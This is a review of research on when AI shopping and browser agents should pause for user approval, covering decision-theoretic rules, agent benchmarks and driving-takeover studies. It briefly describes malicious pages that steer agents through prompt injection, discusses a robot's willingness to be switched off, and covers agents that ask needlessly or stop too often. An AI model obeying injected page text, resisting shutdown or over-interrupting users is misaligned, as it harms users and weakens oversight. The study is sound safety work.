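If the model writes the summary, it can repeat its own misreading. For example, a user asks for a hotel room on 6 July, and the agent picks "06/07" on an American site, where this means 7 June. The agent reports that the room is for 6 July. The summary matches the request, and only the page shows the error, perhaps in a line that spells out the month.

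Text on a malicious page that can steer the agent's actions might also influence its summary. OpenAI counted confirmations among its defences against prompt injection, but the o3 model behind Operator was still susceptible in 20% of OpenAI's tests of such attacks. That figure excludes the effect of a separate monitor that looked for suspicious content and paused the agent.

The live page avoids these problems, but its important facts may be scattered among delivery options and insurance offers, and a desktop page is hard to read on a phone. The page may also be fake, as in the attack on Operator's login. Some errors can appear in both the page and the summary. OpenAI found that Operator tended to read long strings, such as Bitcoin wallet addresses, off the screen instead of copying them, and often got characters wrong. If it types a misread address into a payment form, both may well show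 the same wrong address, and the user can find the error only by checking the original.

A short summary and the page itself work better together, because the user can see from the summary what to check and then check it on the page. Operator's published examples had this form, with the question next to a view of the browser. Taking the merchant and total from the payment request instead of the model's description would also help. The summary would then match the charge even if the model had misread the page, though this would not fix the old delivery address.

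### The case for fewer approvals

Visa expects many of these approvals to disappear. In June 2026, it announced that agents in OpenAI's products would be able to pay with Visa cards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, users would set spending caps, restrict the agent to certain merchants, and choose thresholds for approval. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, said that after a user has approved a thousand purchases, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?"

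OpenAI has similar plans for Wallet. Steele (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the goal is to give agents more control eventually, and Constantin reports that users would set limits on spending, categories or time periods. Both companies have started cautiously, however. Visa promised that customers would have to approve transactions during the beta, and Wallet requires a check for each one.

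There is a reasonable argument for not asking users to approve every payment. Someone who reorders the same paper towels every month has nothing new to decide. A request for approval may arrive during a meeting, and the offer may expire before the user sees the request. For some purchases, there may be no good time to ask. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* gives the example of a coding agent that buys extra computing power while it works.

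Spending limits can also be more dependable than a model's judgement. If the card network enforces a limit when it authorises the payment, the limit holds even if the agent misunderstands the task or follows instructions on a malicious page. A limit of $50 per purchase still allows $500 in a day if the agent makes ten purchases, so the user also needs a daily or monthly limit. Spending limits restrict only the size of a loss. An agent told to find wireless headphones for less than $150, as in Forestell's demonstration, can stay within the limit and buy a pair that doesn't fit. Spending limits also don't prevent unwanted emails or deletions, which have no price.

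Google has begun to add the pieces such a system needs. On 17 November 2026, it announced a Task mode with spending caps for its Gemini assistant (Newsroom America, 2026). Rijo (2026) adds in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that users in the United States can have Gemini pay through Visa and Mastercard tokens. A new page in Google Wallet lists the purchases made through Gemini, according to Rao and AssembleDebug (2026) in *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*. Such a list could partly replace a confirmation if the user checks it while they can still cancel or return the item.

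### Who pays for a mistake

The main objection to fewer approvals concerns disputes. Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers* (2026) reports that banks and retailers worry that agents will overspend or buy the wrong item, and that customers will then complain that they never authorised the payment. Forestell said that Visa would ask, as it usually does, whether the consumer intended to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He acknowledged a new kind of case, in which both answers are yes but "something happened in the middle", and said that Visa was changing its tokens and the data it collects to prevent this.

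The headphones that don't fit are such a case. The buyer did want headphones for under $150, and the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered. A confirmation at least leaves a record of what the buyer agreed to, and Wallet creates one for each approval. That record supports the buyer if the agent orders something else, but counts against a buyer who approved the wrong pair without looking closely. If the buyer set limits but confirmed nothing, the record may show only that the purchase was within those limits, not whether the buyer wanted that pair.

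Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system for purchases by agents, also creates records that can show what information each participant received. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) objects that these records don't help when the agent buys something the user did not approve. The records can show what happened, but someone still has to decide who bears the loss.

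Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item. It is less clear that those protections would cover an agent's poor choice, since that is not a defect. For auto browse, Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases."

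## How can an agent tell that a step needs the user?

An agent should stop for the user when the user's answer is likely to be worth more than the interruption. Decision theory gives an exact form of this rule, but no current agent can apply it directly because it would need the value of every click to the user. Practical methods are rough substitutes, such as lists of risky actions, models that detect problems on the screen, and predictions of when users will step in.

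### The value of an answer

Let *u* be the value to the user of the action the agent is about to take, compared with not taking it. The agent does not know *u*, only how likely different values are. If it decides alone, it does best to act when the average value, E[*u*], is positive and otherwise to do nothing, which is worth max(E[*u*], 0). If it asks a user who always judges correctly, the user approves the action when *u* is positive and rejects it when *u* is negative, which is worth E[max(*u*, 0)] on average. The gain from asking is therefore

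E[max(*u*, 0)] − max(E[*u*], 0),

and the agent should ask when this is more than the cost of interrupting.

Suppose an agent is about to book a hotel room. There is a 90% chance that the room suits the user, an outcome worth +10, and a 10% chance that it is wrong and non-refundable, an outcome worth −50. Booking without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If the agent asks first, the user approves a good room and rejects a bad one, so the average is 0.9 × 10 = 9, a gain of 5.

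Horvitz's threshold for choosing between acting and doing nothing is 50/60 in this example, or about 83%, so an agent that is 90% sure would book the room. If the agent can also ask the user, and an interruption counts as a loss of 4, it should ask unless it is at least 92% sure. At 92%, the expected loss from a wrong booking (0.08 × 50) equals the loss from interrupting.

Users also make mistakes. If the user wrongly approves 40% of bad rooms, asking is worth 9 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 50 = 7, and the gain falls from 5 to 3. An interruption that reduces the value by 4 is then no longer worthwhile. By this calculation, an agent should consult careless users less often, but the error rate depends partly on the agent. Users may approve without looking because a request is vague or because they have already had many that day, so clearer or fewer requests could make asking worthwhile again.

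*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to a different problem, whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off. The paper proves that waiting is never worse than the other choices when the person judges correctly, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. However, the game includes no penalty for waiting. A browser agent that followed this result without accounting for the burden of interruptions would ask before every click it had any doubt about.

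The game's model of human error doesn't suit confirmations very well either. It assumes that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake, and that they reject good actions as often as they approve equally bad ones. Someone who clicks "Approve" out of habit never rejects a good action and is no more careful when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers this case, since it allows any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot has about the action. The robot's best choice then depends on only five statistics.

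The rule also depends on how well the agent judges its own uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, because overconfidence makes a robot hard to correct and it gets little done if it is underconfident. Excessive caution reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, which is a concern for browser agents because a web page may offer dozens of links and buttons.

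If the user could cancel the hotel room for a fee of 1, a wrong booking would cost 1 instead of 50. The gain from asking would be only 0.1, so the agent should book the room, even though it is no surer than before. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, also distinguishes reversible from irreversible actions. It considers a third option as well, gathering more information. An agent that doesn't know whether the hotel has parking can check the hotel's page, and it needs the user only for what it cannot find out itself.

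### Lists of risky actions

With a fixed list, the developer decides in advance which actions could do serious harm, and the agent asks before each of them no matter how sure it is. Operator's confirmation rules and Chrome's list of sensitive sites work roughly this way. A list is predictable, but it works best for actions that always carry about the same risk. The risk of a click varies, since it can open a menu or send a payment.

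Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), combines a list of labelled action types with a separate language model that judges the unclear cases. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. Each type of action has one of three labels. Uploading a file is "always irreversible", so the user has to approve it. Scrolling is "never irreversible" and goes ahead. Clicking a button is "maybe irreversible", so the language model decides whether to ask the user.

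Agents work on the web mostly by clicking, so the second model probably makes most of the important decisions. It can misjudge a page, but the list at least guarantees that the agent asks before an upload. Users can also approve specific websites, and the browsing agent then needs permission to visit any other.

Twelve people each tried Magentic-UI for an hour, running three tasks at the same time, including a pizza order. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to the shopping cart because they considered it low-risk. An item in a cart is easy to remove, so by Magentic-UI's own standard the system should not have asked. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Two preferred more approvals than strictly necessary, while three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan right after requesting the change themselves. Four wanted a third option besides approving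 and rejecting. Their preferences differed so much that no single list of actions requiring approval would have suited all twelve.

### Asking for help when stuck

A check for risky actions won't catch an agent that keeps opening the wrong menu, because opening a menu isn't risky. For these cases, Magentic-UI treats the user as another member of the team, with a written description like the ones its Orchestrator has for each agent. According to the user's description, the Orchestrator should ask the user for help if the task is unclear or if it is stuck, but only after doing its best with the other agents. In each round, the Orchestrator checks whether the current step is complete and whether it needs a new plan.

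Mozannar and colleagues chose this wording by testing the system informally. They had no record of the right moments to interrupt, so they could not measure whether another wording would be better. The length of a run might also be a useful clue. In a set of tasks on real websites, Magentic-UI's median time was 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed.

Mozannar and colleagues tested how human help affects Magentic-UI by having a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, work with files and some calculation. Alone, Magentic-UI answered 30.3% of the questions correctly. When the simulated user had a human-written plan for each question, Magentic-UI answered 51.9% correctly and asked for help on only 10% of the questions. When the simulated user had no plan but ran on a stronger model, it answered 42.6% correctly and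 asked for help on 4.3%.

The simulated user did more than answer the agent's few requests for help, so these large improvements cannot be credited to those requests alone. It also commented on the agent's plan before the work began, and it supplied the final answer when the agent had none, which happened in 18% of tasks in the version with the human-written plan. The agent requested help in only 10% of tasks, which could not account for a rise of 21.6 percentage points even if every request had turned a failure into a success. The simulated user also gave away the answer by accident in 6% of the tasks that the agent answered itself. Unlike a real user, it was always available and never tired of questions.

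### Recognising abnormal screens

Some obstacles are visible on the screen. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,318 tasks recorded on 392 websites and Windows programs, and 200 of the tasks include an obstacle. It may be a login page, a CAPTCHA, an advert, a cookie banner, a page that won't finish loading, a lost connection or a click that has no effect. The agent should report and describe each obstacle to a person. For a login page, a CAPTCHA or a lost connection, that is all it has to do. In the other cases it should also deal with the problem, for example by closing the advert or repeating the click.

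An agent that followed these rules would annoy users by telling them about every advert it could close itself. But the agents that Yang and colleagues tested had the opposite fault. The best of the five, UI-TARS, completed 21.6% of ordinary tasks and 4.7% of abnormal ones. Three general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, completed none of the abnormal ones. When UI-TARS met an unexpected login page on the Chinese site 58.com, it chose to click the site's name, which would have put it in a loop. The drop from ordinary to abnormal tasks is more informative than the scores themselves, because the test is very strict, requiring the agent to match one recorded solution at every step, and current models are much stronger than these five.

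GUI-Robust only tests agents, but in *VeriOS*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained one to recognise problems and ask the user about them. They collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, computers and websites. About 60% showed one of four situations: an anomaly such as a pop-up, a sensitive action such as sharing the user's location, an instruction with missing information, or several options that fit the request. When existing models sorted the screenshots into these four categories and a normal one, they were right only 47% to 61% of the time.

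Wu and colleagues turned each screenshot into two training exercises. In one, the model sees the instruction and the screen, and has to name the situation and write a suitable question. In the other, it also sees the question and the user's answer, and has to choose the next action. The smaller of their two models chose the right action on 57% of the test screens when it practised both exercises for one screen before moving to the next, but on only 41% when the exercises came in random order. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with half the reward for identifying the situation and asking the right question, and half for choosing the right action.

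In use, the agent acts if it considers the screen normal and otherwise asks the user. Once the user answers, it has to act, so it cannot keep asking about the same screen. The table compares the larger trained model with the untrained model that did best overall, showing the share of test screens on which each chose the right action.

| Situation | Best untrained model | VeriOS after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
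| Sensitive action | 78% | 94% |
| Anomaly | 50% | 84% |
| Missing information | 21% | 73% |
| Several options | 17% | 48% |
| Normal screen | 72% | 70% |

Wu and colleagues report an overall gain of about 20 percentage points, but they seem to have compared two different kinds of average. The trained model's total is the plain average of the five rows, while the untrained model's total gives every screen equal weight. The gain is about 16 points if both totals give every screen equal weight, and about 26 if both are plain averages of the rows. The training clearly helped, but the test set was small. The published percentages imply 187 screens, of which only 14 had missing information.

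The trained model did worst when several options fit the request, probably because nothing on such a screen shows that the agent should ask. A login page is easy to recognise, but a list of search results looks the same whether or not the user cares which item the agent picks.

### Pausing when several options fit

*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied these choices with blind and low-vision people, who cannot easily see what an agent has passed over. Four people used a browser agent for a week and gave it 576 tasks that the websites allowed. In 107 of them, the instruction left out something important, such as a travel date, and the agent left the field empty or kept the default. In another 75, several options matched and the agent picked one. One participant wanted the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent chose one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours.

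In interviews afterwards, Peng and colleagues found that in 95% of the cases where the agent had not checked what the user meant, participants never realised there were several valid options. Users can't interrupt over a choice they don't know about, so the agent has to find it. The blind participants in *Are We There Yet?* wanted agents to ask for missing information and check their assumptions before acting.

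The decision rule needs only a small change for these cases. Suppose two flavours of sparkling water are equally likely to be the user's favourite, and the favourite is worth 10 to the user and the other 6. An agent that picks at random gets a result worth 8 on average, and one that asks gets 10, so asking gains 2. For some users, the bother of answering may outweigh that gain.

Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues built, uses a language model to look for such choices at every step. It first takes any action needed to see the options properly, such as sorting the products by price. The model then writes and answers questions, such as whether several products meet the criteria or whether the request leaves out a detail. If any answer is yes, the agent checks whether it has enough information for the user to decide, and if not, it collects more, for example the flavours and ratings. It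 then pauses and presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader.

Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks from the field study. Half of the tasks needed a pause, and an agent succeeded on these only if it paused at exactly the right step. Morae succeeded on 65.6% of them, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's Operator. On the tasks that needed no pause, Morae succeeded on 44.8% and Operator on 55.5%. Overall, Morae succeeded on 55.2% of tasks and Operator on 53.1%.

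That lead depends on the mix of tasks. In the field study, the researchers found an unclear choice in about 32% of the feasible tasks, and at that rate Operator would have led by about 54% to 51%. Part of the difference may have little to do with pausing, because OpenAI had trained Operator to use websites, whereas Morae ran on GPT-4o, a general model. For both agents, about two in five pauses were unnecessary or came too early.

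The test also included simpler methods. The agent made only 19% of the necessary pauses when it was given three examples and an instruction to pause if the user's preference was unclear. It made 58% of the necessary pauses when it questioned itself at every step without first taking the actions needed to see the options, but two-thirds of its pauses were wrong. It often stopped before it had found enough for the user to choose from.

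Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and a basic agent without Morae's pauses. With Morae, they completed more tasks and chose options that better matched their preferences.

### Asking about the wrong thing

Newer models still rarely ask about missing details. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests computer-use agents with simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid, mostly when they want the agent to find information. In such tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions from all the models, only 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and the rest weren't about any requirement.

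The agents did respond to explicit instructions. In tasks that required action on a site, they stopped to ask in 78% of cases when the user had requested a review first, and in 16% when the user had told them to go ahead. Users who want to check the work can therefore make the agent more likely to stop by requesting a review at the start.

Asking the user a question can make the result worse. In one example from *PersonaCUABench*, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the site had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent succeeded when it worked from the original request without asking. It would have done better to trust its own reading of the site than the user's answer. Real users may mislead agents less often, since 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that were not in the task.

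An agent can also ask for something it could have worked out. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that use phones, distinguishes between details the agent can infer from the user's history and details only the user knows. If someone has chosen an aisle seat on every earlier flight, the agent probably doesn't need to ask about the seat. In the test, only 60% to 77% of the agents' questions were necessary.

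Training may improve this judgement. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which is not specific to computer use, scores agents on both the share of their questions that were necessary and the share of necessary questions they asked, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. Reinforcement learning on this score made a 32-billion-parameter model better at asking for help and at finishing tasks, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of work.

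### Learning from the moments when users step in

Developers can also record when users step in and train a model to predict when they will. Guo and colleagues built CowCorpus, a dataset published in February 2026, from 400 trajectories from 20 participants. The participants used an agent called CowPilot, which highlighted each action before carrying it out so that they could stop it. Some tasks were standard, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. The participants chose others themselves, and more than half of those involved looking something up. The paper reports 1,476 human actions out of about 4,200 in total, but its averages per task imply only about 500.

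Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, enforce their preferences or get past a difficult website. Guo and colleagues sorted participants into four groups. "Takeover" users stepped in late and usually kept control, "collaborative" users stepped in earlier and gave control back, "hands-on" users stepped in often and took turns with the agent, and "hands-off" users almost never stepped in. The researchers chose the number of groups before running the analysis, so the data do not show that there are exactly four styles.

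They then trained two open models, Gemma 27B and the smaller Llava 8B, to predict at each step whether the user was about to intervene. Each model takes the current page, the task history and the agent's proposed action as input, and outputs whether the agent should ask the user or continue. Users intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test data. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

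| Model | Steps at which it would ask | Steps where the user did intervene | Step accuracy | Timing score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 0.853 | 0.000 |
| Always asks | 251 | 37 | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| Gemma 27B before training | 221 | 34 | 0.239 | 0.187 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67 | 12 | 0.681 | 0.293 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 16 | 8 | 0.853 | 0.303 |

Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over the untrained models. Gemma's accuracy rose from 23.9% to 85.3%, mostly because the trained model asks less often, whereas the untrained one would have stopped at nearly every step. The trained model is no more accurate than a program that never asks, because users left the agent alone at 85% of steps. It is more useful, since half of its 16 requests came at the right step, but it missed 29 of the 37 user interventions.

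The timing score is meant to give some credit for being close. For each intervention, it is

score = σ(*c* − *α* × Σ*d*²) / σ(1), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *c* is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise. Each *d* is the number of steps between a false alarm and the later intervention, and *α* is the penalty weight, normally 0.2. A correct prediction with no false alarms scores 1. If the model raises one false alarm two steps early and then predicts the intervention correctly, the sum inside σ is 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2, and the score is 0.55 / 0.73, or about 0.75. If the false alarm comes five steps early instead, the score is about 0.02.

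The formula doesn't match the published score for a model that never asks. It makes no correct predictions and raises no false alarms, so each intervention should score σ(0) / σ(1), or about 0.68, which is more than twice the best score in the table. Guo and colleagues report 0, and they don't explain in the appendix how they scored missed interventions. Giving 0 for every missed intervention wouldn't explain the score of the untrained Llava model, which caught none and still got 0.017. A special rule for models that never ask would fit both scores, but they don't mention one in the paper.

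Even if the scores are right, the trained Gemma model's lead over Claude 4 Sonnet (0.303 to 0.293) is too small to mean much with 37 interventions. Claude's score fell to 0.164 when it reasoned before answering, and to 0.149 when it saw two examples instead.

Guo and colleagues also trained separate versions of Llava for three of the styles, leaving out the hands-off users because their data had no interventions. Each version generally did best on its own group. On the takeover group, however, the hands-on version did better than the takeover version, probably because the takeover data had only 11 steps with an intervention.

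Models trained on user interventions learn when users do step in, which may not be when the agent needs them. The training data will miss mistakes that users didn't notice and include times when they stepped in out of impatience. Participants in the Morae field study mostly didn't know that the agent had made a choice for them, so a model trained on their interventions would have learned to carry on at those steps.

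### The user study of PlowPilot

Guo and colleagues put their prediction models into PlowPilot, which is the same as CowPilot except that it prompts the user only when an intervention seems likely. Participants did the same mix of tasks as in the original study, then rated the agent on effort, control, speed and how well it followed their preferences. The ratings were 36.8% higher on average than those for CowPilot. The average rating for whether the agent saved them time rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7.

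These ratings come from only 16 people. Four had taken part in the original study, but the other 12 had never used CowPilot, so they could not compare PlowPilot with it. The researchers compared the ratings from all 16 with the earlier ratings from the original 20 participants. They found no significant difference between the new and returning participants, but a test with only four people in one group would miss all but large differences. For two of the six questions, they report only that *p* was above 0.01, so the difference may have been significant at the usual 5% level.

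Users may well prefer an agent they don't have to watch at every step. But the trained models missed most interventions in the earlier test, and a user who has stopped watching may not notice when the agent fails to ask for help. The ratings measure how people felt about the agent, so they could rise even if more mistakes went through.

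## What has driving research found about taking back control?

Far more research exists on drivers who take over from automated cars than on people who take over from software. Most of the driving research concerns conditionally automated driving, which the car industry calls Level 3. The car steers, brakes and watches the traffic within certain limits, for example on a motorway in reasonable weather. The driver may read or watch a film but has to take control when the car issues a takeover request. At Level 2, which is already common in new cars, the car also steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and may get no takeover request.

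### From the request to stable control

Suppose a Level 3 car detects an accident blocking its lane. It sounds a tone and shows a symbol on the dashboard. The driver looks from a tablet to the road, puts the tablet down, takes the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals. Then the driver decides whether to brake or change lanes, and starts to do it.

The takeover time runs from the request to that first deliberate steering or braking. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) counted an input as deliberate if the steering wheel turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moved more than 10% of its travel, and several later experiments used the same thresholds. The time budget runs from the same request to the moment the automation can no longer handle the situation, which in this example is when the car would hit the wreckage. After the takeover time, the driver has only the rest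 of the budget to complete the manoeuvre.

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed the steps separately in a 2015 simulator experiment with 60 people. One group played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove. The table shows the time by which 90% of that group had completed each step.

| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
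| Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First look at a mirror and at the speedometer | 12–15 s |

Some drivers were therefore in control of the car before they had checked what was beside them or how fast they were going. A sensor in the steering wheel would have registered them as ready. Reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex, and a loud tone is enough to trigger it. Earlier experiments found that drivers take about the same time to get physically ready in different situations, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026). Hands on the wheel therefore can't show whether the driver has understood a difficult scene.

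In this experiment, the late glances did little measurable harm. Compared with people who drove by hand throughout, drivers who had been using the automation braked no later, kept the same distance from the car in front, and had collisions or critical situations about as often. It helped that the test car kept its lane and its distance until the driver switched the automation off.

Even after taking over, drivers need time to steer steadily. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed data from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway. On one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and on another it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Drivers made few steering corrections in the first ten seconds after a switch-off, then a great many, and their steering settled only after about 35 to 40 seconds.

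When the automation switched off on schedule, drivers watched the road more consistently and made more of the small corrections that keep a car in its lane. Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers regain control better when they expect to. But on the other drive, the automation switched off only when people were looking away, so distraction could explain the difference just as well as surprise. The 35 to 40 seconds also refers to smooth steering, which a driver may not need to avoid a crash.

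### Rebuilding awareness of the road

Drivers also have to rebuild situation awareness, which means knowing what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* describes a simulator test of how long this takes. Drivers took control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before reaching a latent hazard, such as a parked van that might hide a pedestrian. A comparison group drove manually the whole way.

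Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016) summarise an earlier finding that younger drivers who had been busy with another task needed at least eight seconds to match the comparison group. Their paper's title, *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers*, gives the result of their own experiment. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) put the time needed at about seven seconds for drivers who had been looking at something else.

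Being aware of the situation may not be enough for a driver to take over well. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) compared awareness with spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can manage and what the situation demands. A driver may know exactly where the surrounding cars are and still find it too hard to merge between them.

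In a simulator study, 57 people each took back control of a car nine times, with light, medium or no traffic and after memory tasks of varying difficulty. The request to take over came seven seconds before the car would have reached a collision ahead. The researchers measured awareness and spare capacity through questionnaires and eye tracking, then tested how much each improved a model's predictions of the takeover. Across 466 usable takeovers, drivers with better awareness responded faster, particularly in reflexive actions such as reaching for the controls. Spare capacity mattered more for the quality of the takeover, as measured by the drivers' own ratings and the car's path.

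The distinction is useful because a warning that explains the scene could improve awareness without making the manoeuvre easier. But the evidence for it is partly circular, because drivers filled in the questionnaire after each takeover, and someone who has just swerved badly may well report that the task was too demanding.

### What makes drivers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. The studies' 520 mean takeover times, one for each group or condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The average was 2.72 seconds, well short of the seven or eight seconds that drivers seem to need to understand the scene.

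Many of the studies compared two conditions directly. The table gives the average difference in takeover time.

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| A visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
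| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |
| The second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| A request the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |

\* Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers take back control much more slowly when holding a device than when using a mounted screen, probably because they have to put the device down and move their arms. They also respond slowly to a purely visual request because they may not see it while looking at a tablet. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers make up for slower reactions by driving more cautiously.

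Drivers with a larger time budget use more of it, to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so takeover times can be long because drivers are being careful or short because they face an emergency. The slowest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers to give drivers enough time instead of trying to make them respond faster.

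They also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. The model predicts 2.15 seconds for an urgent situation with an audible request, a hands-free visual task and no other traffic to consider. Holding a device multiplies this by 1.26, nearby traffic by 1.20 and low urgency by 1.59. With all three, the prediction is 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 × 1.59, or about 5.2 seconds.

Practice may make the published times shorter than they would be on the road. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and drivers were about one second faster the second time. The owner of a Level 3 car might have to respond to a request after months without one.

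### Why the average is a poor target

Takeover times are skewed. Nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second, but there is hardly any upper limit, so most drivers cluster at the fast end and a few take much longer.

Across 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean response time was about 1.12 times the median. If individual times followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for reaction times, with this ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds, half of drivers would respond within 2.4 seconds, but about 40% would take longer than the mean. One driver in 20 would need more than 5.3 seconds, and one in 100 more than 7.4. These figures are illustrative, and real traffic probably has a longer tail because it includes drunk or sleeping drivers.

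If a designer gave drivers only the mean takeover time, about two in five would not have begun to steer or brake when the time ran out. Across studies, takeover times also vary more when the mean is longer (the mean and standard deviation have a correlation of 0.82). A driver holding a tablet is therefore slower on average and harder to predict.

Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control, even when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 drivers take over with no hazard ahead, as they might before leaving a motorway. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers who had been reading a newspaper were slower and varied more than those who had been monitoring the car. The researchers advised designing for this range as well as the average (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial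 to safety*, 2017). *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, a later paper by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that the median time was 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on what the driver was doing.

These times show that a planned request to take back control, such as one for an approaching exit, should come early enough for people to respond at their own pace. Someone who takes 25 seconds under these conditions may be in no hurry, so we can't tell from these times how quickly the slowest drivers could respond in an emergency.

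### Choosing a time budget

Gold and colleagues compared time budgets of five and seven seconds in a simulator at BMW. The participants, who were employees, did a visually demanding task while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. The car in front then swerved aside, revealing an accident in their lane just as the takeover request sounded. They could stop or move into the empty middle lane.

Drivers who had seven seconds to take over first steered or braked after 2.89 seconds on average, compared with 2.10 seconds for those who had five. They used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds to decide, which left 1.2 for the manoeuvre. Three people in the five-second group stopped completely when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder, so many might have missed a car in their blind spot.

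Gold and colleagues also had a group drive manually up to the same accident, without a warning sound. Peak acceleration, whether from braking or swerving, shows most clearly how severe a manoeuvre is.

| Time from the accident's appearance to impact | After automated driving | Driving by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 6.8 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |
| 7 s | 5.7 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Manual drivers reacted sooner and more gently. Drivers who had seven seconds to take over from automation had slightly more time left after their first reaction than manual drivers with five seconds, but they still braked or swerved about twice as hard. Lack of time therefore can't fully explain their rough manoeuvres, and a poor grasp of the situation probably contributed. The groups were small, with 28 people in the two automated conditions and 13 driving manually. The difference between manual and automated driving was statistically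 significant, but the difference in acceleration between the two time budgets was not.

Seven seconds has since become a common time budget in experiments. In their review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint found recommendations from 5 to 15 seconds and argue that no fixed budget suits everyone. They propose that the outcome of a takeover, in both safety and comfort, follows an inverted U as the budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. More time helps up to a point, after which safety hardly improves and the request becomes a nuisance. A driver who sees no reason for a very early request may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

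The curve is a hypothesis that the reviewers drew from the literature, and they call for experiments to measure it. There is little evidence for its downward side. In one study they cite, older people preferred a time budget of 45 seconds to one of 15 seconds.

Their proposed rule is

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

The car would predict the takeover time from data on the driver and the traffic, such as whether the driver is looking at the road. The buffer gives the driver time for the manoeuvre and covers errors in the prediction. In ten experiments with a recommended time budget, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds.

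Suppose a driver is reading a tablet in moderate traffic, and the car predicts a takeover time of 4 seconds. Adding a 6-second buffer gives a time budget of 10 seconds. At 120 km/h the car covers 33 metres a second, so it has to detect the problem about 330 metres ahead. If the driver takes 7 seconds instead of 4, there are still 3 seconds left to change lanes, whereas a fixed budget of 7 seconds would leave none.

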